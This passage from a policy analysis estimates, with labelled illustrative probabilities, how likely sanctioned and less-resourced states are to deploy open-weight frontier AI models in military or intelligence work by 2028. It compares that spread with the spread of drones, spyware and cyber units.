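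The definition of a deployment can affect the count as much as the technology does. In 2019, about 20 countries had armed drones, but 95 had military drones of some kind, according to a Bard College study that Pickrell (2019) reported. A count of states that "have military AI" could be inflated in the same way.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

An open-weight model is easier to get than a Turkish drone but harder to use. A drone is a complete weapon, while a model is no use to an army until somebody connects it to data and other software. Drones are also easier to count, because they appear at parades, on satellite images and as wreckage, whereas a model can run out of sight on a ministry's server.

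Spyware is a closer comparison because it is software, but governments buy it as a finished service. Feldstein and Kot point out that a buyer needs no hacking ability of its own, since the company supplies training, updates and technical support. A government that downloads Kimi K3 gets no support team. Judging by the prices, money probably wouldn't stop these spyware buyers from running a model. Chile's investigative police paid 2.2 million euros for spyware and Estonia made a down payment of $30 million, while two servers able to run K3 would cost roughly $1 million with their equipment.

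Free hacking tools are more like open-weight models than commercial spyware is. Feldstein and Kot describe APT36, a hacking group based in Pakistan, which downloaded a free spyware program called XploitSPY and changed it slightly before using it against officials and activists. That took some skill, but far less than writing the program. Packaged models like those Z.ai reportedly installs on governments' premises would be closer to commercial spyware, and if many governments buy them, the spyware rate will become the better guide.

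A government starting a cyber unit has to recruit people and create a chain of command, but one that already has a unit can simply give it an AI model. AI could therefore spread through existing units faster than the units themselves spread. On the other hand, Blessing's dataset can include units with almost no capability, so the growth in their number overstates the growth in capability.

### What a count of zero can rule out

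Suppose investigators checked all 67 countries in the CNAS index and confirmed no case. If each country had the same chance *p* of being a case, independently of the others, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>67</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.4 per cent, so at any higher rate the investigators would have found at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives nearly the same limit of 3/67, or about 4.5 per cent.

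That assumes the investigators would recognise every case. If they detect only one in five, *p*/5 replaces *p* in the formula, and the upper limit rises to about 22 per cent. Finding no cases could therefore mean that almost no country runs such a model in its operations, or that more than one in five do. Finding one case would also leave the rate uncertain, with an upper limit of about 7 per cent under perfect detection and 35 per cent under one-in-five detection.

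The one-in-five figure is invented, but spyware gives an idea of how good detection can get. About five of the 74 governments in Feldstein and Kot's list appear only as buyers of forensic tools, which leaves roughly 69 spyware buyers. The British agency counted more than 80, so open sources had found at most about 86 per cent of them. This comparison is loose because the two counts use different definitions and periods. Spyware researchers also had evidence that they are unlikely to get with AI. They could examine victims' phones for traces of spyware, whereas using a model to summarise someone's intercepted messages leaves that person with nothing to examine. A data breach in 2015 also exposed internal emails and customer invoices from Hacking Team, one of the largest spyware sellers.

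The 67 countries are also the wrong group for some purposes, because many of them are rich. If 30 of them are less-resourced, the limit for those 30 would be about 10 per cent if every deployment is detected and nearly 50 per cent if only one in five is. For a group of five heavily sanctioned states, a count of zero gives a limit of 45 per cent even with perfect detection. With one-in-five detection it gives no limit, because all five could be running such models without anyone confirming it.

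Countries also don't make these decisions independently. They buy from the same few suppliers, copy their neighbours and react to the same events. Twenty-three countries got their first armed drones from Turkey within a few years because one seller had a popular product. If the 67 countries behaved like only 20 independent ones, the upper limit on the rate would be about 14 per cent if every deployment were detected and 70 per cent if only one in five were. One new product could also make an earlier count of zero useless within a year or two.

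States have been able to download frontier-class models for about two years, so 67 countries have had about 134 country-years to act. About 1 per cent of the countries without armed drones obtained them each year in the 2010s, and about 5 per cent did each year after 2022. The chance of counting no deployments after 134 country-years would be as follows.

| Pace of spread | If outsiders detect every case | If they detect one in five |
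|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year, like drones in the 2010s | 26 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year, like drones after 2022 | 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent |

Observing no deployments would practically rule out the faster pace if every deployment were detected, but if only one in five is detected, it favours the slower pace by only about three to one, which is modest evidence.

### Four steps to a working deployment

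A more direct approach is to estimate how likely a state is to complete each step. The state has to want its own copy, obtain the weights, host the model on suitable hardware and integrate it into its operations. Blessing gives a reason to separate the steps. He argues that the usual statistical methods handle military innovation badly because they treat a process with several stages as a single event.

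The probability of a deployment is then

P(wants) × P(obtains, if it wants) × P(hosts, if it obtains) × P(integrates, if it hosts)

The two sets of numbers below are illustrations, not measurements. They concern whether a state with a serious security motive will use its own copy of a frontier-class model in military or intelligence operations by the end of 2028. The last column shows the result when one step is set to its high value and the others to their low values.

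| Step | Low | High | Result if only this step is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants its own copy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 per cent |
| Obtains the weights | 0.9 | 0.95 | 7 per cent |
| Hosts the model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 per cent |
| Integrates it into operations | 0.3 | 0.6 | 14 per cent |
| **All four** | **7 per cent** | **36 per cent** | |

Integration affects the result most, because its high value is twice its low value. Obtaining the weights has little effect, because its probability is already close to 1. This would change if the United States and China both stopped their firms from publishing weights. If the chance of obtaining a recent model fell to 0.3, the high estimate would drop from 36 to 12 per cent.

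Well-known forecasts about the spread of AI mostly concern the step that matters least here. Amodei forecasts when other models will catch up with Mythos, and Choussat forecasts what a powerful model will cost. Neither estimates the probability that a government will use such a model. Commey assumes in his baseline that a sophisticated adversary will wait an average of 1.05 years for an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and that defenders will wait 1.43 years. At those rates, 85 per cent of the adversaries and 75 per cent of the defenders would have one within two years. But these rates are inputs to his model and not predictions.

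Armed drones provide a little evidence on how often states use the technology they acquire. Of the 26 countries that had armed drones in 2022, Drone Wars UK was sure that 22 operated them. Eleven had carried out strikes across borders and nine within their own borders. These groups may overlap, so between 11 and 20 of the 26 countries, or 42 to 77 per cent, had used their drones in strikes. Drones come ready to use, so the chance that a state integrates a downloaded model is probably lower. A range of 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable.

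If an intelligence service needs a year to connect a model to classified data and test it, the finished system may work but no longer count as "frontier-class". A state that doesn't need its system to meet that definition would have a better chance of success than these numbers indicate.

Each probability also has to describe only the states that have completed the earlier steps. Suppose that half the states in a group are eager, with a 0.9 chance of wanting a model and a 0.5 chance of integrating it if they do, and the other half are indifferent, with a 0.1 chance of each. Multiplying the group's averages gives 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. The correct figure is 23 per cent, because most of the states that want a model are eager ones, which are also more likely to integrate it.

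### Sanctioned states and low- and middle-income states

North Korea and Iran have stronger motives than Ghana or Nepal to run their own copy of a model, partly because American providers ban their hackers' accounts. They also have military organisations that could use one. North Korea is one of only seven states in Blessing's dataset whose cyber force dates from before 2000, and Iran set up its Cyber Defense Command in 2010. Feldstein and Kot list neither country as a spyware buyer. States that can't easily buy ready-made tools may be more used to building their own, although getting modern chips is harder for them.

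Most low- and middle-income states could legally buy or rent the chips. Fewer want their own model, and a government content to rent a model doesn't need the weights. About one country in three had a sovereign AI project of any kind by mid-2026. The table therefore assumes that 40 per cent of these states will want to run their own copy of a frontier-class model by the end of 2028, and that 20 per cent will want one for military or intelligence work. Their spyware purchases suggest that more would be interested if they could buy a finished product.

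The figures below are again illustrative and cover the period to the end of 2028. The last step is demonstrating the model to an audience, keeping it in weekly use in any government office, or using it in real military or intelligence operations.

| Group and outcome | Wants | Obtains | Hosts | Last step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned: demonstration | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 38 per cent |
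| Sanctioned: routine operation | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 26 per cent |
| Sanctioned: military or intelligence use | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 17 per cent |
| Low- and middle-income: demonstration | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 21 per cent |
| Low- and middle-income: routine operation | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9 per cent |
| Low- and middle-income: military or intelligence use | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 per cent |

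The difficulty of hosting a model limits the sanctioned states about as much as the last step does. If North Korea obtained sixteen modern chips, its probability of hosting would rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, and its chance of military or intelligence use would roughly double to 34 per cent. More chips would help a typical low-income state much less. Even if it were certain to be able to host a model, its chance of such use would rise only from 3 to 6 per cent, because few of these states want a model for that purpose and even fewer have the staff to integrate it.

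The group with the lower rate could still produce more cases, because it is much larger. With five sanctioned states and 125 low- and middle-income ones (again, invented numbers), the table implies about one case of military or intelligence use in the first group and four in the second. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that *some* less-resourced state will do this by the end of 2028, but should usually give any particular state a low probability.

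Outsiders might hear of very few of these cases. If they detected one in five on average, they would expect to confirm about one of the five, and there would be a roughly 36 per cent chance that the public count was still zero at the end of 2028.

A supplier could raise the estimate for poorer states by selling a model together with servers, installation and training, much as Turkey sells drones as a complete package. If this raised the probability of hosting from 0.6 to 0.8 and of integration from 0.3 to 0.6, these states' chance of military or intelligence use would rise from 3 to 9 per cent, even if no additional government wanted a model. If demand for models behaves like demand for drones, a good product would also increase it.
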